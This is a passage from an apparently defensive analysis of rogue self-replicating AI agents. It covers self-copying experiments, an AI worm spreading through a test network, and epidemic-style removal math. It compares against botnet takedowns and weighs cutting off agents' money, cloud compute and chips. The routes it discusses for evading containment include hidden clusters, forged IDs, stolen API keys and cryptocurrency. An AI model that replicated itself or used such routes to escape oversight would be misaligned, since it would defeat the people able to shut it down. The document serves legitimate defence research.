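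Kurtzer's points are not equally important to a defender. The instruction to spread matters a great deal for judging whether an agent would ever copy itself unprompted, but much less for estimating how capable a hidden population could be, because a criminal can give the same instruction. The open port is a more serious limitation, because a test in which every target has one cannot show how many real devices are as exposed, or how a small model would cope with the others. Many real devices are badly protected, though, and an expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* says that owners often lose track of networked cameras and building controls and seldom patch them. If the agents also relied on the testing software to start them, the experiment did not fully demonstrate the last step of self-replication.

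### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. As of early December, none of the three experiments had shown a small model doing so.

Palisade's results make it plausible that a small model could install copies of itself. Qwen3.5-35B never managed to do so, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 13% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter mark, succeeded in a third of its runs. Its task was easier than it would be for an agent on a television box, which may have to improvise because software for running models is written with GPU servers in mind. But some small models can already improvise on unfamiliar hardware. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight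 of nine types of hardware.

Small models can also improve with experience without changes to their weights. Nolan reports that when they left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A population of agents could therefore get better at spreading across a common type of device. The notes help with recurring problems, so they should help less against a defender who keeps changing the problem.

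If the forecast comes true, small models will be able to match what GLM-5.2 did in a simplified test, but they will still run slowly on cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such models to take days to double, which gives defenders some time to remove copies before it grows large.

### Borrowing a bigger model

An agent on a weak device can use a model running on another machine. In the Toronto network, 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU, so the worm's copies on those machines sent their queries to a model running elsewhere. A camera or a printer could therefore take part in an attack that required a model its own processor could not run. If one machine with a GPU became overloaded or unavailable, the copies could switch to another.

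In this arrangement, the devices that give an agent its reach don't have to run its model. It is the more immediate of the two ways around the trade-off because it doesn't need better models. The machine that runs the model could handle a larger one than a television box ever will. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for an open-weight model several times the size of Palisade's largest.

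The drawback is that the population then depends on a small number of conspicuous machines. A hijacked GPU server would be under a heavy load that its owner could not explain, and it would receive requests from many devices with no legitimate reason to contact it. An investigator who found the server could use those connections to trace the other infected machines. Once every machine that can run the model is disabled, the remaining devices may still be infected, but they can no longer adapt. Guan and colleagues' claim that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm can therefore hold only while at least one machine capable of running the model survives.

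For practical reasons, all 15 runs of the main experiment used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. The worm therefore never ran out of computing power, and the experiment did not show it running on stolen GPUs. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues accept that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it realistically would, since a worm that started with one GPU could face a bottleneck.

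The supply of machines is uncertain too. Guan and colleagues note that millions of GPUs of the classes they used have shipped, while Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable ones. Both can be true because many GPUs are behind company firewalls. Devices could also query a company's frontier model through stolen accounts, which would bring the agents close to *f*, but the company could then read and refuse the requests.

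Better small models would be a more lasting solution for hidden agents, which would no longer need conspicuous machines. They would also make a hidden population more dangerous to anyone whose defences do not improve. But the techniques that improve small models usually improve large ones too, and defenders can run large models openly. So progress in small models raises *r* without necessarily closing the gap between *r* and *f*.

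### How far behind the frontier

The agents' model could lag for two reasons. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the open-weight models that fit on inconspicuous hardware are less capable than the largest.

The first lag can be estimated from tests by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. If GLM-5.2 was still the best open-weight model for such work when Zhou and Freeman published their tests in October, open-weight models were then about eight months behind. The lag varies by skill. SecureWorld reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model at finding bugs, which would make the gap smaller for that task. Unreleased models, which count towards *f*, make the overall gap larger.

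The second lag is harder to measure. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single GPU, did as well as the two-month-old GPT-5.4 and better than the six-month-old Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison favors the small model because it had to copy only its own weights, while the others moved a model more than four times the size. With 36 to 48 runs each, the true success rates of Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 could also be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Hacking skill also hardly separated the leading models on this task. The Toronto worm used a 2025 model that was relatively small and not state of the art, yet it spread through an undefended network.

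Agents hidden on hijacked GPU servers would probably be eight months to a year behind the frontier in hacking. Those confined to household devices would probably be a year or more behind in general ability, and would run far more slowly. If small models do match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, they will be roughly where the frontier was in February on one simplified task, a lag of about ten months even on the test that suits them best.

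At the current pace of progress, being eight months or a year behind the frontier is a considerable gap. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of task an agent can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long as the frontier model can, and a model a year behind, tasks an eighth as long.

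The estimate would fail if agents got hold of a frontier model's weights and somewhere to run them. Then *r* would equal *f*, at least until the companies built something better. But each copy would need dozens of data-centre GPUs, so few could exist, and they would have to run where an owner, a cloud company or a government can cut the power. Air and colleagues suggest that such an agent might train or adopt a smaller model to lower its hardware needs. It could then spread more widely, though its hidden copies would be less capable than the original.

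## Removing copies faster than they spread

Rogue agents hidden on modest hardware would have to run weaker models and compensate with more copies. Defending against them is therefore partly a matter of removing copies faster than they spread, which depends more on how quickly each side can act than on how intelligent it is.

### How fast is fast enough

Suppose the number of copies doubles at regular intervals when nobody interferes. The growth rate per day, *g*, is then ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time in days. Defenders can slow this growth by blocking a share *p* of new infections, for example by patching the flaws that agents use to get in. They can also find and shut down running copies at the removal rate, *d*. A population of *N* copies then grows by

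(*g*(1 − *p*) − *d*) × *N*

copies per day, so it shrinks when *d* is greater than *g*(1 − *p*).

Zhou and Freeman expect that small-model agents would need days to double. With an illustrative doubling time of three days, *g* is 0.231, and defenders have to remove about 21% of the copies each day to stop the growth. If they also block half of new infections, removing about 11% a day is enough. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 copies over 30 days.

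| Copies removed each day | New infections blocked | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | About 1,000,000 |
| 14% | None | About 11,000 |
| 14% | Half | About 360 |
| 26% | None | About 130 |

If defenders block nothing, they must remove half of all copies within one doubling time of starting up to keep the population from growing. Even if they removed every copy as soon as they detected it, Mandiant's median detection time of 10 days would be fast enough only if the population took more than 10 days to double.

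A single sweep, however thorough, only delays the spread. Removing 99% of the copies in one day sets the population back by fewer than seven doublings, or 20 days in this example. Defenders have to keep removing copies at the necessary rate until few enough remain to track down individually.

The model assumes constant rates, which is reasonable for a few weeks but not for years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tried standard epidemic models on six years of data about Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, but abandoned them partly because quite different infection and recovery rates fitted the data equally well. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic mathematics to AI agents, treats the threshold as something to estimate for each deployment, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure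 can shift it. Nobody has measured these rates for rogue agents in the wild, so 21% is an example and not a target.

The model also leaves out reinfection, which makes the defenders' task harder. *AgentWorm* (2026) includes it in a projection for 40,000 running copies of OpenClaw, an AI agent program, in which malicious content passes from one agent to the next. Each agent contacts five others per cycle, and cleaned agents can be infected again. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection settles at about 95% or more of the population. If they clean half, between about a third and three-fifths remain infected by the same formula. These figures are projected, not observed, and they describe hijacked assistants rather than rogue agents copying themselves. In both cases, though, cleaning a machine achieves little if it stays open to the next copy.

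### Copies that defenders cannot see

Removal works much less well when some copies escape detection altogether. Suppose that defenders cannot detect 10 of the 1,000 copies, or any copies that those 10 make, and remove 26% of the others every day. After 30 days, the visible copies have fallen from 990 to about 125, while the hidden ones have grown from 10 to about 10,000. The total starts to rise again after about 11 days, but the defenders would see only a steady decline in the visible copies.

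*Collective Loss of Control* gives a general method for modeling such mixtures. Each type of infected agent has its own rates of spread and removal, and the expected numbers of new infections of each type are arranged in a matrix. The matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether the whole population can sustain itself. If visible copies produce only visible copies and hidden ones only hidden ones, the spectral radius is the larger of the two types' reproduction numbers, so removing visible copies quickly cannot compensate for removing no hidden ones.

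Blocking new infections works against hidden copies, because a patched flaw keeps an intruder out whether or not anyone notices the attempt. But blocking half of new infections only lengthens the doubling time from three days to six. Staying hidden may slow the copies more, since they could not retry failed attacks as freely as the Toronto worm did. If they needed 12 days to double, there would be fewer than 60 after a month instead of 10,000.

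Visible copies need a different response from hidden ones. Removing 100,000 visible copies at a rate of 21% a day means dealing with about 21,000 machines on the first day. If the copies share a recognisable trait, a simple program can list the machines, and none of them needs new analysis. Defenders need software that can act on the whole list, and they need the authority to use it, which no model can supply, however capable it is.

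Faster software does not help remove copies that match no existing rule. Somebody must first notice something new about them, and a more capable AI might do this and raise the removal rate above zero. But KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, pointed out that most people have no practical way to inspect the traffic on their home networks, so a frontier model at a security company may have no records to analyse. Copies can also be found without skilled analysis. Even one that could fool every analyst may be noticed because it raises the electricity bill of the computer's owner.

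### How a takedown works

Defenders have decades of experience with botnets, networks of hijacked machines that criminals control remotely. The machines usually depend on a channel for instructions, and most takedowns start with that channel.

Defenders first have to understand the channel. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, was difficult because infected computers passed instructions to one another instead of all contacting one server. In 2014, investigators redirected the computers' requests for instructions to substitute servers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. A Justice Department speech says this required private security experts to study the software for weaknesses and a federal court to issue two orders, one to identify the infected computers and another to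 set up the new server.

Security specialists call such a substitute server a sinkhole. It cuts the machines off from the criminals and records the internet address of every machine that contacts it. In the GameOver Zeus case, the FBI passed these addresses to a government response team, which distributed them to other countries and to companies that could help the victims.

Redirecting traffic can require daily work. Conficker generated a list of 250 new domain names every day, and its makers needed to register only one of them to reach the infected machines, so defenders had to register or block all 250. Asghari and colleagues recount that small errors on two occasions in March 2009 allowed the makers to update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 names a day. Once analysts had worked out the algorithm, though, a simple program could produce the same list in advance. The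 remaining work was getting domain registries around the world to act on it in time.

Seizing the criminals' servers is more direct but requires a court with power over the company that hosts them. In March 2026 American investigators seized domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists about 20 companies and other organisations that helped, including cloud providers and PayPal.

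Redirection and seizure leave the malicious software in place, but whoever controls the instruction channel can send an uninstaller through it. This is probably the quickest way to reach a high removal rate, because one command goes to every machine listening. It also alters strangers' computers without asking them, which is legally more delicate than redirecting their traffic. The Justice Department stressed that law enforcement never accessed the contents of victims' computers during the GameOver Zeus operation.

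The remaining option is to work through companies that already have power over the machines. An internet provider can quarantine an infected customer, and a software company can sometimes do more with less effort. In July 2026 Google acted against NetNut, a network that sold access to at least two million home devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to control the devices and set Play Protect, Android's security service, to disable the apps involved. This approach reaches only devices the company can control. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes how the company went to court over a botnet that had compromised more than 10 million devices running an uncertified version of Android without Google's security protections.

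### Four botnets and what happened afterwards

| Botnet | Size | Main action against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of computers | Defenders blocked its domains from early 2009 | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Investigators redirected its traffic in 2014 | Infections down 31% within weeks |
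| Mozi | Up to 1.5 million devices over several years | Someone pushed an uninstaller in late 2023 | About 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025 |
| Kimwolf | About 2 million devices | Defenders disrupted its control servers in December 2025 and March 2026 | Rebuilt within days of one disruption; a hardened version was active from February |

The defenders were far better at cutting infected machines off from the criminals than at cleaning them. The U.S. Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active GameOver Zeus computers were out of the criminals' control, but that the number infected had fallen by only 31% (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). That is a decline of about 0.9% a day over roughly six weeks. Conficker declined at a median rate of 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, across the 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues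 studied.

These declines are slow compared with the 21% a day in the example. Removal at the GameOver Zeus pace would shrink a population only if it took more than 11 weeks to double. At the Conficker pace, the doubling time would have to be more than about a year and a half. The comparison slightly understates what defenders can do. The true removal rates were somewhat higher, since the declines are net of any new infections, and cleaning up was less urgent once the criminals had lost control.

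A shortage of skill doesn't explain the delay. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind Conficker before anyone detected the worm, and removal tools were freely available. Several countries set up national centres to notify infected users through their internet providers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. They suggest that some providers may have considered a neutralised botnet too small a threat to justify the cost. Conficker seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers. A more capable AI could have written better notification letters, but providers would still have had to send them and users would still have had to act on them.

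Kimwolf posed the opposite problem because it grew back faster than defenders could clear it. It mainly infected cheap Android television boxes, which it reached through residential proxy networks, which route customers' internet traffic through other people's homes. Benjamin Brundage, a student and founder of the security firm Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity that Kimwolf almost doubled in size in a week in early December 2025. After its control servers were disrupted, he watched it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. If "almost nothing" meant 2,000 devices, Kimwolf was doubling about every five hours. At that rate, defenders would have had to remove half of all new infections within five hours to keep it from growing.

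No realistic clean-up could have matched that. Closing the route Kimwolf used to spread helped, but only partly. Brundage had traced the new infections to one proxy company, IPIDEA, and warned it and 10 others in December. IPIDEA blocked that route, which in the model's terms raised *p* instead of *d*. Synthient published the flaw in January, which slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, but imitators then adopted the method and competed for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

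In February 2026 Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered a version of Kimwolf designed to survive the kind of disruption that had hit the botnet twice in December. It finds its control servers through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, which is copied across thousands of computers. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, there is no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize, and nobody knows whether the original developers made this version. Researchers were still able to trace the control servers to a network registered in Saint Petersburg, but an American court order is unlikely to shut down machines in Russia.

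Police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of running the Kimwolf botnet. In November, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Google and its partners had dismantled another botnet, made up of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Badly protected devices have remained available after every operation so far against the people who exploit them.

### What carries over to agents

Botnet takedowns succeed largely because defenders do not have to clean the infected machines. A computer cut off from Conficker's makers remains infected, but it receives no instructions. An agent that runs its own model would not need to wait for instructions, so cutting it off from a command server, if it had one, might not slow it down at all. Defenders would have to rely on clean-up, which has been the least successful part of fighting botnets.

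The Mozi botnet is the closest existing parallel, because it kept spreading without its creators. Its devices, mostly routers and video recorders, find one another through a decentralised network, and each can pass the malicious program to others. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, long after somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, had sent out an uninstaller. A 2022 study had found about 17,000, though the two studies may not have counted in the same way. Nobody appeared to be maintaining Mozi, and it was still spreading through old, well-known flaws.

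If a program that cannot plan can persist for years on neglected devices, an agent would not need great intelligence to do the same. The uninstaller seems to have made little lasting difference, since Mohammed and colleagues found that the 2025 count was similar to those from 2019 and 2022. But Mozi had not grown either, and a rogue population that stayed at that level would be a persistent nuisance, like the old viruses Dietterich described.

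Agents that change their behaviour would make some familiar methods less useful. Every Conficker machine of a given version used the same algorithm, so researchers could predict what all of them would do from one analysis. But a detection rule drawn from one copy of something like the Toronto worm might miss the next. An uninstaller would also be harder to deliver, because it needs a channel through which every copy accepts updates. Agents might have no such channel, or might inspect what arrived through it. If nobody is directing the agents, there is also nobody to arrest, though this may be a small loss, since Conficker's decline began before the arrests of 2011.

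Methods that act on the machine rather than the program should also work against rogue AI agents. An internet provider that disconnects a television box also disconnects any program running on it, however novel the program's behaviour. Closing a route such as IPIDEA's stops any agent that depends on it. The legal procedures can be reused too, since courts, police forces and companies have already worked out how to seize infrastructure in several countries on the same day.

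Agents also give device owners more reason to remove them than ordinary botnet software does. Kimwolf uses little of a television box's capacity between attacks, and Conficker's victims had few reasons to care about the infection. But running a language model takes up most of a small device's memory and processing power, so an owner whose box can no longer play films has a reason to unplug it. If weak devices instead use a model running on a hijacked GPU server, defenders can target that server much as they would an ordinary botnet's command server.

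### Can anyone shut down hidden clusters?

Agents might avoid other people's devices and run on chips they had bought or rented under false identities. METR judged in 2024 that shutting down agents in such hidden clusters would be impractical. Its researchers disagreed about how many agents there could be, which depends on how much money and hardware the agents could obtain.

The case for METR's judgement does not require superhuman agents, since a competent group of human criminals could rent servers from companies that do few checks on their customers, or hire people to buy graphics processors in shops and run them in ordinary offices. If the agents organised themselves into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, with different suppliers and security habits, finding one cell would reveal little about the others. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks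 organised this way. Some countries might also decline to help.

Requiring owners to register chips would make it harder for rogue agents to hide, but it would not catch all of them. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, discusses a proposed treaty under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The treaty is meant to enforce a halt in AI development, but the register could also help find rogue agents. A cell with a single eight-chip server would fall below the limit, while the 60 or more chips needed for a 5-trillion-parameter model would be nearly four times the limit. The rule would therefore tend to push hidden agents towards smaller models, unless they could link several small clusters over the internet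 and accept the loss of speed.

It is also reasonable to doubt that rogue agents could operate at a large scale. Each additional cluster needs money, electricity and usually a human helper, and each leaves records that may lead investigators to the next. A few cells could survive by being inconspicuous, but a population using a noticeable share of the world's chips could not. Legitimate companies would still have far more hardware, and governments alarmed enough to search for clusters could also restrict sales of new chips.

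These positions are compatible if METR's judgement is about eradication. Shutting down every hidden cell may well be impractical, because some would be of the undetected type, whose removal rate is close to zero. Even so, the slow growth of physical clusters helps defenders keep the total small. An agent can copy itself to a hijacked television box in minutes or hours, but buying chips, finding premises and recruiting a helper could take weeks. If the number of clusters would otherwise double every 90 days, defenders would have to remove about 0.8% of them a day to keep the total steady, which means finding half of them within 90 days of setup. Ordinary police work might achieve that rate against careless agents. Against careful ones, it would depend on whether investigators, or their AI, could tell a rogue tenant from a legitimate start-up within three months of the lease starting.

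## Cutting off computing power and money

A rogue agent that rents an office or a server has to deal with companies that could turn it away, including those that sell or rent it chips and those that move its money. If these companies cut it off and it can't switch to other suppliers, defenders may not have to find the agent.

### What happened when spammers lost their banks

The best evidence that cutting off money can work against automated crime comes from the spam trade of about 15 years ago. Botnets advertised counterfeit drugs and software, and the people behind them had to collect money from ordinary customers, nearly always by card. For a study published in 2011, researchers placed 76 card orders with the advertised sites and worked with the card issuer to find out which banks received the money. Three banks served the sites behind more than 95% of the spam in the study, according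 to the follow-up paper, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). That figure is a share of spam, not sales, and the orders went through 13 banks in all.

Few banks would take spammers as customers. A bank is liable for refunds if a seller disappears, so banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months. A spammer could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue, and finding another could take weeks.

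The follow-up tracked 40 sales networks over two years, making 429 successful purchases that involved 30 banks. During that time, companies whose brands the sellers were abusing began to identify the sellers' accounts through their own test purchases and complain to the card networks. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. McCoy and colleagues then tried to buy from the same sales network again and recorded what happened.

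| After the account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints led sellers to change banks much more often than to close. The difference in the last row is negligible, and some purchases may have failed only because sellers had learned to recognise the researchers.

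Counterfeit software sellers were the exception. No further purchase from them succeeded in 38% of the cases with a complaint (six accounts out of 16), compared with 18% of the cases without one. Six accounts are too few to prove much, but the sellers' own messages suggest the same effect. In late November 2011, one network told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in an underground forum soon wrote that all such networks had closed. Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, later said that 90% had closed, apparently referring to the software sellers, and that new ones shut down quickly.

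McCoy and colleagues credit persistence for the success of the campaign against the software sellers. It pursued every network and each new account the networks opened, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take the networks as customers. The campaign against online pharmacies was less thorough, and many survived by miscoding their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy transactions miscoded this way rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Even so, GlavMed, one of the largest pharmacy networks, stopped taking orders in June 2012 because it could not process payments. By 2016 sellers of counterfeit goods had come to depend on "bullet-proof" card processing services, according to the summary of a talk at a USENIX conference (2016).

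A calculation shows why persistence matters. Suppose a new account takes 14 days to open and lasts 30 days before a complaint closes it. A seller with one account can't take payments about 32% of the time, but a seller with three independent accounts is cut off only 3% of the time. If defenders get each account closed after 7 days instead, the seller with three accounts is cut off 30% of the time.

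None of this required advanced technology. An investigator needed a payment card, a few tens of dollars for each purchase and a card network willing to act on the result.

### Could agents get paid?

METR estimated in 2024 that rogue agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking a small share of business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and persuades a company to transfer money. The figure is plausible because human criminals already make a lot of money this way despite banks' controls. The fraud is also harder to stop than sales of fake Viagra, because there is no shop where investigators can make a test purchase to identify the account receiving the money, and the victim may not notice the fraud for days.

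The money still has to go into an account. A bank can see who sent it, how old the receiving account is and where the money goes next, and it can hold a transfer or freeze an account. An agent would therefore need a steady supply of accounts in other people's names, which makes identity checks important.

In 2025 those checks looked like a serious barrier. AISI's *RepliBench* tested abilities that an agent would need to replicate itself. One of its 20 tests required the agent to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card. The models failed this test completely, although they could navigate cloud companies' websites and handle cryptocurrency. Some tried to draw the card from scratch with basic graphics code. AISI expected models to do better at this test as image generators improved.

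Scores have since risen, at least overall. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 tests. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tasks were simplified, though, and AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

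An agent may not have to forge identity documents itself. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground site that sold more than 10,000 fake identity documents for about $15 each. The documents could get past the checks on major platforms. The paper calls them AI-generated, but *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that such sites seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing. If so, people were selling forgeries that could defeat many identity checks before any agent could make them.

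Forgery detectors do not yet make up for this. When Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards of an unfamiliar kind, even the strongest model accepted more than a quarter of them as genuine. If a bank relied entirely on a detector that misses 25% of fakes, and each attempt were independent, an agent that made 10 attempts with $150 worth of documents would have a 94% chance of opening at least one account. Real banks check more than the picture, so this overstates the danger, but one weak check does little to stop an applicant that can keep trying.

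A better detector would help, so a more capable model might be worth having here. A bank can also cryptographically verify the chip that some identity documents contain. This could help more, because no improvement in image generation will defeat it. However, the check requires a suitable reader, so it is unavailable in many online applications, and it does not stop a criminal who uses somebody else's genuine document.

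Banks also monitor accounts after opening them. They have already found some AI agents in customer accounts, according to Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026). But a customer may have asked an agent to pay bills, so automated behaviour is not enough to identify a rogue agent.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm would establish which legal person is behind an agent, what the agent may spend, what evidence links its actions to somebody's instructions, and who can revoke its authority. An agent with no owner could not pass these checks honestly, but it could pose as a human customer or as a shell company's assistant. The scheme therefore can't be more reliable than the identity check on the person or company behind the agent.

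An agent that both earned and spent cryptocurrency might never need a bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that whoever holds the cryptographic keys to a wallet controls the money in it, whether or not anyone has verified their identity. Some services that sell access to models already accept cryptocurrency, and some cloud services are beginning to. However, business email fraud mostly brings in ordinary money, and converting it to cryptocurrency usually requires an exchange. Exchanges that check their customers' identities can refuse or freeze an account, but they face the same forged documents as banks.

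An agent might keep its savings in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, because their value holds steady. This creates another chokepoint, because Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze the tokens at a given address, and anyone can follow transfers on a public ledger. Freezing tokens takes no intelligence, but the issuer has to know which addresses to freeze and act before the agent swaps the tokens for something that has no issuer, such as bitcoin. Simple software can trace money from a known theft through hundreds of addresses in seconds, so any delay is more likely to come from getting someone to authorise the freeze. A capable model might help by linking addresses that no direct payment connects.

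METR's estimate is therefore more convincing as a measure of what agents could steal than of what they could keep.

### Turning money into chips

If agents did manage to keep $175 million a year, they could rent 10,000 H100s around the clock at an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip.

A cloud company knows the name a customer gave, how the customer pays, how many chips are running and how much data goes in and out. To learn what the chips are computing, it would usually have to look inside the customer's machine, which its contracts may forbid. Even then, it might not be able to tell a rogue agent from an honest customer, because many honest customers also rent GPUs to run language models all day. Complaints from victims, or signs that the machine is scanning other networks, are better clues. Once the company has a reason to act, it can switch the machine off in seconds. The skill it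 needs before then depends on how convincing the agent's cover story is, although the agent doesn't need a cover story if the company never asks for one.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Because the proposal was aimed at foreigners, an agent could try to avoid the full check by using a stolen American identity.

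Export law leaves a larger gap. The department does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so a data centre in Southeast Asia can generally rent advanced chips to a customer in China even where shipping the same chips there would require a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would allow the department to restrict such rentals. In late July the bill was awaiting a Senate vote, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested that it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. Its sponsors are concerned with Chinese companies rather than rogue agents, but it might help against agents indirectly by giving cloud companies a reason to find out who their customers are.

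Agents with money could also buy chips, and METR thought they could do so through ordinary retailers or shell companies. Congress has been considering a bill to track chips, the Chip Security Act, though its purpose is to stop smuggling to China. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers advanced chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for checking that nobody had diverted them.

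That mechanism could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a location signal from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that "periodic" inspections may give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

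The law remained unsettled in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China on December 3, and that members of his committee want the bills in the defence package.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will do little against rogue agents. The committee's version does not cover chips bought and used inside the United States. A location signal also doesn't show what a chip is running, so it would not expose an agent whose chips are at their declared location, which might be the office of a shell company.

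Electricity use may expose a large operation sooner. An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 of them need about 13 megawatts, or as much as about 10,000 American homes. If agents divided the chips among 100 sites, each site would use about 130 kilowatts, which is far too much for an ordinary small office but normal for a data centre or a cryptocurrency mine.

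### Revoking access to models

A company can cut off agents that call its model if it knows which keys to cancel. GajShield's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About 600000* describes how attackers, apparently human, found a poorly protected web page belonging to a METR researcher and got the agent behind it to reveal an API key. They used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 of credits, or nearly $29,000 of free computing a day.

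A daily spending limit would have capped that loss without any AI. An agent that used each stolen key only a little would be harder to notice, and the company might then have to detect it from the content of its requests. An attacker can split a break-in into requests that look harmless individually, so a capable model that reads them together may catch what a simple filter misses. The companies that face this problem own the frontier models, so they would not need anyone else to give them access.

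### Agents that pay nothing

Theft is the main gap in all these controls, because an agent on a hijacked machine needs no bank account, rental contract or purchase order. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, accessible hardware.

| Control | Who can act | Agents it can stop | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and card accounts | Banks, card networks | Those that sell to the public or receive stolen bank transfers | Those that earn and spend only cryptocurrency |
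| Exchange checks, stablecoin freezes | Exchanges, token issuers | Those that convert or store stolen money | Those that hold bitcoin or need no money |
| Cloud checks and shutdowns | Cloud companies | Those on rented GPUs, including large models | Those with a convincing front company, or on machines outside the cloud |
| Model access | AI companies | Those that call a company's model | Those that run open or stolen weights |
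| Chip tracking | Chip makers, governments | Those on smuggled chips | Those on chips that are where they should be |

The agents that no row covers are mostly those running open-weight models on other people's equipment. If that equipment is household devices, the agents will have little computing power. The 15 television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's demonstration together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, two million boxes, about as many as Kimwolf infected, would produce 52,000 tokens a second. One data-centre chip that handles many requests at once can produce at least 1,000 tokens a second with a model of similar size, so the whole botnet would match about 50 such chips at most. It could still do harm, since even a weak device can send spam or flood a website with traffic, but it could not support many capable agents.

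Hijacked GPU servers are the more serious part of the gap, because a handful of them can match the computing power of a botnet of millions. When an agent hijacks a cloud account, the legitimate customer gets the bill and can spot the misuse there. But customers may not check their bills promptly, and somebody used METR's key for three weeks. If the agent hijacks a server that a company owns, the only bill may be for electricity.

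### Ten thousand chips against the rest

If every control failed and a rogue population assembled 10,000 H100-class chips, it could run about 160 copies of a model with 5 trillion parameters, or thousands of copies of a small model. Each copy could serve several agents at once.

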